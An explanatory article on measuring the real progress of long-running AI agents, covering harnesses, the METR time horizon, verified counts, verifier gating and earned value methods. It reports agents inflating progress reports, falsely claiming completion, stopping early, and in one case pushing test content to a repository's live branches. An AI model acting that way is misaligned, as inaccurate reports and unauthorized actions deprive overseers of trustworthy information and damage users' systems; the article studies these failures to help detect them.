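# Measuring the Real Progress of Long-Running AI Agents

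## Long-running agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, receives the results and acts again in a loop. Long-running agents do this for hours or days on a single task, such as moving a large codebase to a new framework or compiling a research report, mostly without a person watching each step. Whoever assigned the task will want to know how much is done, and the easiest source is the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Measuring an agent's progress therefore means finding out how much of the task is complete at a given moment, using a method that works even when the agent is mistaken.

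### How a run works

Suppose a company wants to replace an old database. Two hundred internal reports, such as payroll totals, monthly sales and stock levels, draw on it, and the company gives an agent up to 60 hours to rewrite them for the new one. A rewritten report counts as done when it gives the same figures as the old version for each of the past twelve months. A condition like this, set before the work starts, is called an acceptance criterion. The test, program or person that decides whether the work meets it is called a verifier. For this job, a short script that runs both versions of a report and compares the output would be enough.

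The run begins when software sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as commands to read a file, edit a file and query a database. The model responds with a tool call, perhaps to open the payroll report. The software executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses its next action. A job of this size can take thousands of these rounds.

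The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists its parts: the control loop, the sandbox in which tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, the logic for retries and recovery, and the management of any helper agents. The survey uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, whereas in looser everyday use the word means the model running inside its loop. The distinction matters because the survey found that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, so the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness.

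One reason is that a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a 60-hour run will usually outgrow it. The harness then condenses the older material into a summary or restarts the model with notes from the earlier work. Each continuous stretch of interaction is a session, and a single attempt at a task can span many sessions as long as something preserves its state between them. Chen and colleagues criticize the field for conflating the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to and the persistence of information between sessions. These vary independently, so a model with a huge context window may still begin every session without any information from the last. In the database job, the model that starts on the ninetieth report may have no trace of the twentieth except a line in a notes file marking it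 as finished.

The agent may also start subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of the task in their own context window. For example, it might give ten subagents twenty reports each. A subagent typically returns a short message, and the main agent does not see the work behind it. The main agent's running total of finished reports can therefore be based on claims it has not checked.

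Every run has a budget in hours, money or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The harness tracks spending automatically, but spending is a poor measure of progress. In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues tested agents on simulated websites where they had to wait for an event and then respond to it. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two versions of one harness. In the first, the agent slept for a set number of seconds and then checked the page again. In the second, the harness watched the page and called the model only when something changed. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, the sleeping agent cost a median of $4.65 per task and completed 56 tasks out of 100, while the second version cost $0.48 and completed 69.

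### Who decides that the work is over

A harness needs a rule for when to stop the agent. It can run a verifier after each stretch of work and stop once everything passes, or it can run until the budget is gone. Many harnesses instead stop when the model signals that it is done, either by replying without a tool call or by calling a special tool that declares the task complete. This is convenient because many tasks have no verifier, but it means that the agent's own judgment of its progress determines whether work continues. If the agent in the database job concludes at hour 35 that all 200 reports are finished, the remaining 25 hours go unused, even if some of the reports still need work.

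Agents sometimes stop too soon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) classifies 32 failed runs by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, and attributes half of them to the agent giving up too early.

In SentinelBench, an agent ends its run by submitting a contact form to the user. The harness then cancels all remaining events and queries the website's database to determine whether the agent succeeded. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the awaited event never happens, so an agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool passed 70% of these tasks, while every other pairing of model and tool passed at least 95%. In the logs, Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues found it giving up early and submitting the form with a message that it had looked and had not found what it was waiting for. A harness that registered only the submission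 would have recorded the task as finished, even though the agent had reported not finding the event.

### Three records

Evidence about a run comes from three sources. The first is the self-report, which is anything the agent says about its own work, whether in a status line, a progress file or a final message. It is short and readable, and a busy overseer may read nothing else.

The transcript is the harness's log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It includes the agent's self-reports, but it also shows what the agent did, including whether it ran the comparison script, on which reports, and with what output. The drawback is length, since few people will read thousands of rounds. Where subagents did the work, the relevant parts are in their transcripts, not the main one.

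The last of these is the environment state, which is the current condition of the files, databases or outside systems the agent works on, regardless of what the agent says about them. Nobody can determine it by reading what the agent wrote. Someone has to check it directly, by running the reports or querying the database, and will learn only about the things they thought to check.

All three can disagree without anything exotic going wrong. Take the database job at hour 30:

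| Record | What it contains | Reports done |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A progress file lists 100 reports as rewritten and checked | 100 |
| Transcript | The agent rewrote 100 reports but ran the comparison on only 84, all of which passed | 84 |
| Environment state | Someone runs the comparison on all 200 reports now | 76 |

The agent marked all 100 reports as checked but compared only 84, because it rewrote the last 16 in a hurry. At hour 26 it changed a date function that many reports share, and 13 reports that had passed now give wrong figures. The other 71 are still correct, as are 5 of the 16 it never compared, for a total of 76.

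The overseer should use 76 as the number of reports that work. The other records are still useful. Only the transcript shows that a single edit broke 13 reports, so one more edit may repair them. The progress file may contain information that appears nowhere in the environment, such as the agent's reason for leaving the payroll reports until last. But neither record can replace the comparison. A tool result in the transcript was accurate when the harness logged it, but at hour 30 it may be four or twenty hours out of date.

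### The METR time horizon

The best-known figure about AI and long tasks is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes for leading models. It is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on the majority. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

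p = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that a human completes in time *t*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each model a value of β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a horizon, *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that first study.

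The figure has since grown greatly. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented results from new evaluations of public models. Citing the news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

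A work week is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and when METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for models, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement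 than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The kind of task also matters. METR built its original suite from self-contained tasks that a program can score. The update adds open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal also relays an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam estimated the time horizon on real-world tasks, at an 80% success rate, to be about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

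Even a perfectly accurate horizon would be of little help to someone overseeing one run. The horizon is measured in the time tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an average over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer can't tell from the horizon which of these groups a particular task belongs to.

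The scoring discards information that might have helped describe a run in progress. Kwa and colleagues record every result as a success or failure, and if a task has a continuous score, they apply a threshold that represents human performance. A run that fell just short of the threshold counts the same as one that achieved nothing. Their formula for a model's chance of success includes the task's length but not the time elapsed, so the prediction is the same at hour 30 as it was before the run began.

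METR's definition of a task can help an overseer judge when counting finished parts is a fair measure of progress. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. By that rule, 200 unrelated reports would be one short task done 200 times, and counting the finished ones would be a fair measure. But the shared date function makes the migration a single long task, and it also allowed one edit at hour 26 to undo 13 reports.

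At hour 30 of a 60-hour run, it is hard to tell whether half the work is done. The elapsed time is weak evidence because the agent may have spent it badly. A hundred reports that pass the comparison would be far better evidence, though the agent may have begun with the easy ones. The final result gives a firm answer, but it comes 30 hours too late to act on. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers have responded by scoring the steps along the way. They warn that the scores used to train agents and the scores used to evaluate them may then rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

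## What counts as progress on an unfinished task

Progress on a task is a change in the environment state, measured against acceptance criteria set in advance. In the database job, the agent makes progress when the number of reports that match their old versions goes up. Reading the old payroll report, writing a plan and recording "90 reports done" in a notes file don't change that number.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, wrote this as a formula. Suppose a task has *K* checks, and let *C*ₘ(*s*) equal 1 if check *m* passes when the environment is in state *s*, and 0 if it fails. Progress is then the share of checks that pass:

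Φ(*s*) = (1/*K*) · Σ *C*ₘ(*s*)

Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two other alarms, Gym and Work. An agent that only reads the list of alarms scores zero. One that changes the time and turns off Gym scores two thirds, although the task still counts as failed because Work is on. If it then turned Gym back on by mistake, its score would drop to one third. They include only checks that fail at the start, since otherwise an agent would get credit for whatever was already true.

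They used the formula to train small models, rerunning the checks after every turn and rewarding the turn by the change in Φ. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, their smallest model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only final success. Their largest model led by only 0.2 points, so the measure helped most where agents often failed partway.

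The criteria for progress have to be set before the work starts, because anyone who picks them afterwards can pick ones that the work happens to meet. Progress also has to be measured from the environment. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' status reports, a program reads the runtime state and records the true stage of the task before anything reads the model's reply.

### Activity, output and outcome

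Activity is the effort that goes into a job, measured in tokens, hours, tool calls or commits (saved sets of code changes). Output is what the effort produces, such as documents or code. Outcome is the effect someone wanted. For the database job, that means the company can switch off the old database and still pay everyone correctly. A rewritten report is output as soon as the file exists, but it counts towards progress only once it passes the comparison. Even 200 passing reports don't guarantee the outcome, because the comparison covers only the past twelve months and the staff may never switch over.

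Activity is the easiest of these to count and the easiest to inflate. Fortune (2026) described a leaderboard that a Meta employee built to rank the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Their combined usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Two months later Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta and Amazon had scrapped their tracking after employees had bots do useless tasks. According to DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, a leaderboard can push people to change how they work, but activity figures alone give too little context to judge performance.

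Agents also produce activity without progress when nobody is ranking them. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of agents' runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and later tested each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the code was already correct. The agents spent most of those steps running tests and rereading files. Some of this checking was useful, because the agents could not see the benchmark's tests and needed their own evidence that the fix worked. But a progress bar based on steps would have kept moving long after the code was correct, and would have started moving long before the agent changed anything. Qwen3-Coder, one of the models, typically made its first edit at step 30. In 82% of its runs that reached a correct fix, that first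 edit was the fix, so measured progress went from zero to complete in one step.

The same gap appears in the work of people who use AI tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their work changed over the following 30 weeks. They then added up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

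| Stage of the work | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions) | 1.3 |

In September 2026, Eastwood reported on the study for MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, and compared a 180% rise in coding activity with a 30% rise in releases. The 180% figure includes agents that work alone. These agents cannot publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate their effect on releases. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases. The release figure also rests on far fewer developers, since most had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool.

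Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work still needed to review, combine and publish the code. In their model, each stage needs both the previous stage's output and some human effort. They estimate that even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if human effort stayed the same. They fitted the model to autocomplete alone. Agents did better than it predicted at several later stages, probably because agents also help with the work there.

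App stores give some evidence about outcomes. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users have no more attention to give. Either way, measuring lines of code would have shown a huge gain from the tools even though use of the resulting apps barely grew.

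### Counting verified work

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, give exact definitions for jobs with a number attached, such as finding 100 files or repairing 20 records. The target is *N*. A verifier assigns each unit of work *x* a value V(*x*), which is 1 if it accepts the unit and 0 if it does not. If *D*ₜ is the set of distinct units that the agent has submitted by step *t*, the verified count is the number of them that the verifier accepts:

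validₜ = |{*x* ∈ *D*ₜ : V(*x*) = 1}|

Submitting the same unit twice adds nothing, because *D*ₜ contains only distinct units. The job is complete when validₜ reaches *N*. A false completion is a final message that claims the job is done while validₜ is below *N*. If the agent gives up or turns to the user at that point without claiming success, Cai and colleagues call it premature stopping. Progress inflation means that the agent reports a higher count than the verifier accepts. They measure the size of a misreport as

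|reported − valid| / max(1, *N*)

where the maximum only prevents division by zero.

At hour 30 of the database job, the progress file lists 100 of the 200 reports as finished, but only 76 work. The agent has inflated its progress, with an error of 24/200, or 0.12. This is not a false completion, because the agent has not claimed that all 200 reports are finished.

Dividing the error by the target makes sense at the end of a job but can hide large errors near the beginning. If an agent with a target of 200 reports claims to have finished 10 when only 2 are valid, its error is 0.04, although its figure is five times the valid count. An overseer deciding whether to trust the agent's next status update should also compare the reported count with the valid count directly.

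### Refusing to let the run end

If a verifier can count accepted work during the run, the harness can keep the agent working until the count reaches the target. If the agent tries to finish or hand the job back to the user before then, the harness blocks the attempt. Cai and colleagues call this verifier gating.

The researchers tested gating on two kinds of job. In the search jobs, an agent had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items, such as source files or tests, in one of three open-source projects. In the data jobs, it had to complete 3, 5, 10 or 20 small units, such as checking a column in a table or repairing a file's metadata. Each job had a fixed budget of 30 to 180 steps. They ran three OpenAI models in two basic agent programs, each with an ordinary harness, a gated harness and one that also tracked progress. In search jobs, the tracking harness recorded which items the agent had submitted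 and which result pages it had seen, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new pages. In data jobs, it steered the agent back to unfinished units and made sure the agent ran the checks.

The table gives the number of jobs completed, with the two agent programs combined:

| Job and harness | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ordinary | 4 of 72 | 22 of 72 | 17 of 72 |
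| Search, gated | 4 of 72 | 26 of 72 | 25 of 72 |
| Search, tracking | 52 of 72 | 52 of 72 | 53 of 72 |
| Data, ordinary | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Data, gated | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Data, tracking | 24 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

Gating alone did little, because forcing agents to continue produced more activity but only sometimes more progress. In the data jobs, it ended premature stopping, but every gated run used its whole budget without reaching the target. GPT-4.1 did get about 2.5 units accepted per job instead of 1. In the search jobs, many agents spent the extra time resubmitting items, and the duplicate rate rose in five of the six pairings of model and program.

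The zeros in the table reflect the basic agent programs as much as the models. GPT-5.4 did not get a single data unit accepted in either the ordinary or the gated harness. With general-purpose memory software and no gate, it completed 46% of the same data jobs in one setup and 42% in another, compared with 25% in the tracking harness. Commercial agents did much better on the larger searches. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine searches for 50 items, but only three of nine for 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items and the remaining count did not change those results. The samples are small and the models are no longer the best available, so these results are weak evidence of how often today's agents fall short.

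A harness without a verifier can also reject an agent's attempt to finish, leaving the agent to recheck its own work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested this with seven models on two coding benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while costs rose to about 1.5 to 1.8 times the usual level. The best versions of review by a separate model raised accuracy at least as much and cost far less. Rechecking sometimes did damage. In one task, when asked to recheck its work, Kimi K2.7 Code pushed test content to the live branches of a repository and left it there. It failed the task, which it had passed without the request.

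Gating also assumes that the target is reachable. Suppose the new database lacks a table that three payroll reports need. The verified count can then never reach 200, and a gated agent will use up the rest of its 60 hours. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes premature handoff, when an agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover, from over-persistence, when it continues after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness whose stopping rule allows for both problems. An evaluator returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and separate hard limits cap the attempts, time or resources. This rule is better than simple gating as long as "blocked" also requires evidence, because otherwise an agent can stop early just by reporting that it is stuck.

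### Gross and net progress

Gross progress is everything the verifier has ever accepted, and net progress is what it would accept now. In the database job, gross progress at hour 30 is 89 reports: the 84 that passed the agent's own comparisons and the 5 that first passed in the later check. Net progress is 76, because the date-function edit broke 13 of them.

*Push Your Agent* measures gross progress, since V(*x*) does not change with time and an item that passes stays counted. This works for a search, where finding one file can't make another invalid. *ProCredit* measures net progress by rerunning every check on the current state, so work that has since broken no longer counts. A long task with shared parts needs the net figure, even though it requires more checking.

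The gross figure is still useful for comparison. If it keeps climbing while the net figure stays flat, the agent is breaking old work about as fast as it finishes new work. The two figures can differ even on short tasks. Cim and colleagues found that in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

### Hard cases for the definition

Useful work can add no progress under this definition. If the agent spends four hours testing an automatic translator for the reports and discovers that it garbles every date, progress is zero because no additional report passes. The definition still holds, since the company asked for working reports and has no more of them than before. The forecast does change, because the agent can now avoid a bad approach. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction in training. A turn that only reads the environment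 gets no reward of its own, but it shares the credit for later progress.

If the purpose of a task is to find something out, the acceptance criteria should state that. For example, a negative result can meet the criterion "Determine whether the translator handles dates correctly, with a test that someone else can rerun." The criterion must be set before the experiment, or an agent could present any unproductive work as a discovery.

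The definition of net progress still holds when a rewrite makes things worse before it makes them better. Suppose the agent replaces the faulty date function, 40 more reports fail for two hours, and then 95 pass. Net progress falls from 76 to 36 and then rises to 95. All three figures are correct, and the changes add up to a gain of 19, the same as if the dip had never happened. However, someone who measures during the dip might stop the run. In all six settings where Cim and colleagues tracked this, agents that broke a correct fix repaired it more often than they left it broken, so a fall in the count is poor evidence that a run has failed. The overseer also has to decide which copy of the work to measure. If the agent does its rewrite on a separate copy, the version in use stays at 76 until the new one replaces it.

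Discovering more work does require changing the total. Suppose the agent finds 40 reports that nobody had listed. The number of working reports is still 76, but the share falls from 38% of 200 to just under 32% of 240, although nothing has got worse. Keeping the total at 200 would give a steadier figure, but it would leave out the 40 new reports. The criteria therefore can't all be fixed before the task begins. It is enough to fix the criteria for each unit before work on that unit starts, and to have someone other than the agent approve every change to the total. Otherwise, the agent could reach 100% by declaring the difficult reports obsolete. Anyone reporting progress should give the count, the total, and the date the total last changed.

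The definition also fails when units differ greatly in difficulty. If 180 of the reports take ten minutes each and the other 20 take 90 minutes each, both groups need 30 hours of work. An agent that has finished all the easy reports and none of the hard ones has completed 90% of the reports but only half of the work.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their formula weights all checks equally. Cai and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping their units fairly easy, but the results still varied widely by type. With the tracking harness, agents completed every data job made up of file validation and none made up of consistency checks. Where such differences matter, each unit needs a weight *w*, such as an estimate of the hours it will take:

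weighted progress = Σ *w*ᵢ · V(*x*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here V(*x*ᵢ) has to be the verifier's current verdict, so that the result measures net progress. The sums cover every unit in the job, including those the agent has not started. Earned value, a project control method, uses planned budgets as the weights. Like the criteria, the weights must be set before the work starts, because an agent that set them afterwards could give the most weight to whatever it had already finished.

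## Earned value and other measures from project control

A verified count shows how much of a job is complete. To judge whether the remaining money and time will cover the rest, an overseer also needs to compare the count with a plan. Many managers of large engineering projects do this with earned value management (EVM), which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1960s. They budget each piece of work in advance and add up the budgets of the finished pieces. They then compare that total with the budget for the work planned by that date and with what the finished work actually cost.

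### Why spending and elapsed time do not show progress

*What EVM Is*, a chapter of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guide, gives the example of a contractor who must lay four miles of railroad track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the contractor has laid only one mile and spent $2 million. The job seems to be under budget if you look only at spending, but at this rate the full four miles will cost $8 million and take twelve weeks.

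The project had used half its money and three quarters of its time, but only a quarter of the work was complete. Spending and elapsed time could not have shown this, and they are no better as evidence of an agent's progress.

### The formulas, with an example

Suppose an agent has five days and $10,000 to migrate a large program's 200 modules to a new framework. A module counts as done when it passes its tests. The plan is to spend $50 on each module and finish 40 a day.

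PMI's *Earned Value Management* (2026), a guide from the Project Management Institute, a professional body, builds everything from a few amounts of money:

- Planned value (PV) is the budget of the work that the plan expected by now. After day 3 that is 120 modules, or $6,000.
- Earned value (EV) is the budget of the work the agent has finished, whatever it really cost.
- Actual cost (AC) is the money spent so far. In this example it is $7,000.
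- Budget at completion (BAC) is the budget for the whole job, $10,000.

The standard measures follow from these:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost variance (CV) | EV − AC | Below zero, the work has cost more than its budget |
| Schedule variance (SV) | EV − PV | Below zero, less work is complete than the plan expected |
| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV / AC | Budgeted work completed per dollar spent |
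| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV / PV | Work completed as a share of the work planned by now |
| Estimate at completion (EAC) | BAC / CPI | Final cost if efficiency stays the same |

The plan fixes PV and BAC, and the harness records the spending, so only earned value is difficult to obtain. It depends on how many modules the agent has finished, which the agent reports as 150. The test logs give a gross count of 110 modules that have passed their tests at least once. The net count is 100, the number that pass when the overseer reruns all the tests.

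| | Agent's report (150) | Ever passed (110) | Pass now (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV | $7,500 | $5,500 | $5,000 |
| CV | +$500 | −$1,500 | −$2,000 |
| SV | +$1,500 | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| CPI | 1.07 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| SPI | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| EAC | $9,333 | $12,727 | $14,000 |

An overseer who relies on the agent's report will conclude that the job is ahead of schedule and will finish $667 under budget. The rerun shows that the job is late and heading for a $4,000 overrun. The agent has spent $70 per working module, so the remaining $3,000 will pay for about 43 more, leaving 57 unfinished.

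The size of the error is easy to predict. Substituting the formula for CPI into the forecast gives

EAC = BAC / (EV / AC) = AC / (EV / BAC)

The forecast is therefore the money spent so far divided by the share of the work completed. If an agent overstates its completed work by half, as this one does, CPI and SPI rise by half and the forecast cost falls by a third. The forecast depends only on the budgets' relative sizes, so it is still right if $50 was too little for every module by the same proportion. But if the agent did the easy modules first and the other hundred cost twice as much each, the final bill will be $21,000 instead of the forecast $14,000.

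A further index tests whether the original budget is still achievable. The to-complete performance index divides the remaining work by the remaining money:

TCPI = (BAC − EV) / (BAC − AC)

With the net count, the TCPI is $5,000 / $3,000, or 1.67. The agent would have to complete $1.67 of budgeted work for every dollar it spends from now on, compared with 71 cents so far. GAO's *Analyze Performance*, another chapter of the guide, suggests treating a cost target as too optimistic when the TCPI exceeds the CPI by more than five percentage points. Here the gap is 96 points. The agent's own figures give a TCPI of 0.83, well below its reported CPI of 1.07, so the same test would not flag the target.

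The indexes can also help an overseer distinguish lateness from waste. PMI gives the example of a project with an SPI of 0.90 and a CPI of 0.80, which it interprets as spending money faster than it produces results. The net figures for the migration show the same pattern. Extending the deadline would not solve the problem, because each additional module would still cost $70.

### Crediting unfinished work

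The calculation so far gives a module its full $50 when it passes and nothing before that. Project managers call this the 0/100 rule. Other rules give some credit earlier, and GAO's *EVM Process* describes when each is suitable.

To compare them, suppose that of the 150 modules the agent reported as done, 100 pass their tests and 50 compile but fail. The agent has not started the other 50. Earned value then depends on the rule:

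| Rule | How a module earns credit | EV | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | $50 when it passes | $5,000 | 0.83 |
| Weighted milestones | $10 when it compiles, $40 when it passes | $5,500 | 0.92 |
| 50/50 | $25 when work on it starts, $25 when it passes | $6,250 | 1.04 |
| Estimated percent complete | The agent rates the failing modules as 90% complete | $7,250 | 1.21 |
| Level of effort | Credit accrues with time, as planned | $6,000 | 1.00 |

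The same work can thus look 17% behind schedule or 21% ahead of it.

The 0/100 rule leaves the least room for opinion, if a verifier decides what has passed. But a large unit earns nothing for a long time and then everything at once. GAO recommends the rule only for work that starts and ends within one reporting period. An overseer who reads the figures every few hours should therefore divide the job into units that take the agent no more than a few hours.

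Weighted milestones suit longer units of work. Someone must judge in advance how much each milestone is worth, but after that anyone can check whether the agent has reached it. GAO advises at least one milestone in every reporting period. Benchmarks that give agents partial credit at checkpoints require a similar choice of weights.

The 50/50 rule is also mechanical, but it rewards starting work. Starting work on a construction project usually means committing people and materials, but an agent can open all 200 modules and change a line in each within minutes. Under this rule, that would earn $5,000 before any module passed. GAO limits such formulas to small pieces of work that span no more than two reporting periods. Even that limit may not be enough for agents, because starting a task takes them so little effort.

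Estimating a module's percent complete leaves the most room for opinion. GAO asks that the estimate be based on objective, quantifiable work, and PMI warns of tasks that stay "90% done" for three weeks. If the agent supplies the percentage, earned value only converts the agent's own estimate into dollars.

Level of effort is meant for activities with no product to measure, such as managing a program. In an agent run, coordinating subagents or watching a server might qualify. Such work never shows as behind schedule, because its earned value always equals its planned value. GAO calls the method subjective and suggests a closer look when it covers more than about 15% of a budget, though that isn't a hard limit.

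GAO also lists physical measurement, which tracks progress by counting completed units, such as feet of cable. Counting the modules that pass is similar, but a finished module can break later.

### Work that needs doing again

In the migration, ten modules passed and later broke. GAO's guide handles repairs mainly through the budget. It suggests that planners put expected rework into a separate work package, a small task with its own budget, so that normal revision doesn't look like an overrun. They can also hold back a management reserve for unexpected effort, including effort caused by errors, but they may not use it to hide an overrun that has already happened.

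Suppose the plan includes a $1,000 rework package and releases some of it as earned value whenever the agent repairs a module. The agent would then earn more by breaking a module and fixing it than by getting it right the first time. Under a safer rule, a repair restores only the module's original $50.

The guide lists negative values for completed work, which mean that earned value has fallen, among the errors and anomalies that analysts should look for before they trust the data. GAO gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, whose contractors' reports over 17 months contained unexplained negative entries, meaning that work had become "unaccomplished" during the month. GAO also found costs recorded with no corresponding work, and work that nobody had scheduled. The contractors could explain the anomalies when asked, but had not always recorded the reasons. GAO concluded that the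 entries distorted the forecasts and recommended that NASA require an explanation for each one.

In an agent run, a negative entry may be accurate. If one edit breaks ten modules in an hour when no others pass, earned value for that hour is −$500. Removing the credit at once gives an earlier warning than leaving it in place, which would keep earned value at $5,500 and hide the damage until spending on repairs lowered CPI. GAO's demand for an explanation is still useful, because the transcript will usually show which edit came before the failures.

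### Earned schedule

SPI works well until a project passes its deadline. After that, planned value stops rising because all the work was scheduled to be complete, while earned value keeps rising towards the same total. As *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* explains, SPI therefore approaches 1 as the last activities finish, even on a late project. Schedule variance likewise returns to zero, so neither final figure shows whether the project finished late.

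Earned schedule, which the project analyst Walt Lipke introduced in 2003, repairs this by measuring the delay in time instead of money. It asks when the plan expected the amount of work that is now complete. That moment is the earned schedule, ES. With AT as the actual time elapsed, Lipke, in *Schedule Performance Impact from Rework*, defines:

SPI(t) = ES / AT

SV(t) = ES − AT

In the migration, 100 modules pass after three days. The plan expected 100 modules after 2.5 days, so the earned schedule (ES) is 2.5 days. The time-based schedule performance index, SPI(t), is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, and the agent is half a day behind. Dividing the planned five days by 0.83 gives a forecast of six days.

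At this point the two indexes agree, because the plan expected work at a steady rate. They separate after the deadline. The following table assumes that the agent continues to gain 33⅓ working modules a day and that someone approves the extra money:

| Time | PV | EV | SPI | ES | SPI(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | $6,000 | $5,000 | 0.83 | 2.5 days | 0.83 |
| Day 5 | $10,000 | $8,333 | 0.83 | 4.2 days | 0.83 |
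| Day 5.5 | $10,000 | $9,167 | 0.92 | 4.6 days | 0.83 |
| Day 6 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.00 | 5 days | 0.83 |

The agent works no faster between day 5 and day 6, but SPI rises from 0.83 to 1.00. SPI(t) stays at 0.83, and the final schedule variance is minus one day when measured in time, rather than zero when measured in dollars.

*Refining earned schedule* cites a 2007 study by Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde in which a method based on earned schedule predicted project duration better than the alternatives. This supports using such a method to predict when an agent will finish, although the evidence comes from conventional project control, not agent runs.

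Earned schedule will be wrong if the count of completed modules is wrong. With the agent's figure of 150 modules, ES would be 3.75 days and the forecast finish would be day 4. Neither version of the index accounts for the order in which work must happen. Suppose 60 of the remaining modules depend on a shared login component that the agent has not yet managed to migrate. The agent can keep earning value by migrating the others, and the index will show the delay only when those run out. GAO advises checking whether late work lies on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finish.

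### What goes wrong in large projects

Earned value compares work with a plan, so it needs a plan that still describes the work. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) shows that without one, the data can be unusable. GAO reviewed 14 contracts for US missile defense and found the earned value data for two of them too unreliable to analyze. Those two made up half the budgeted cost of the 14, so GAO did not estimate a total overrun for the group.

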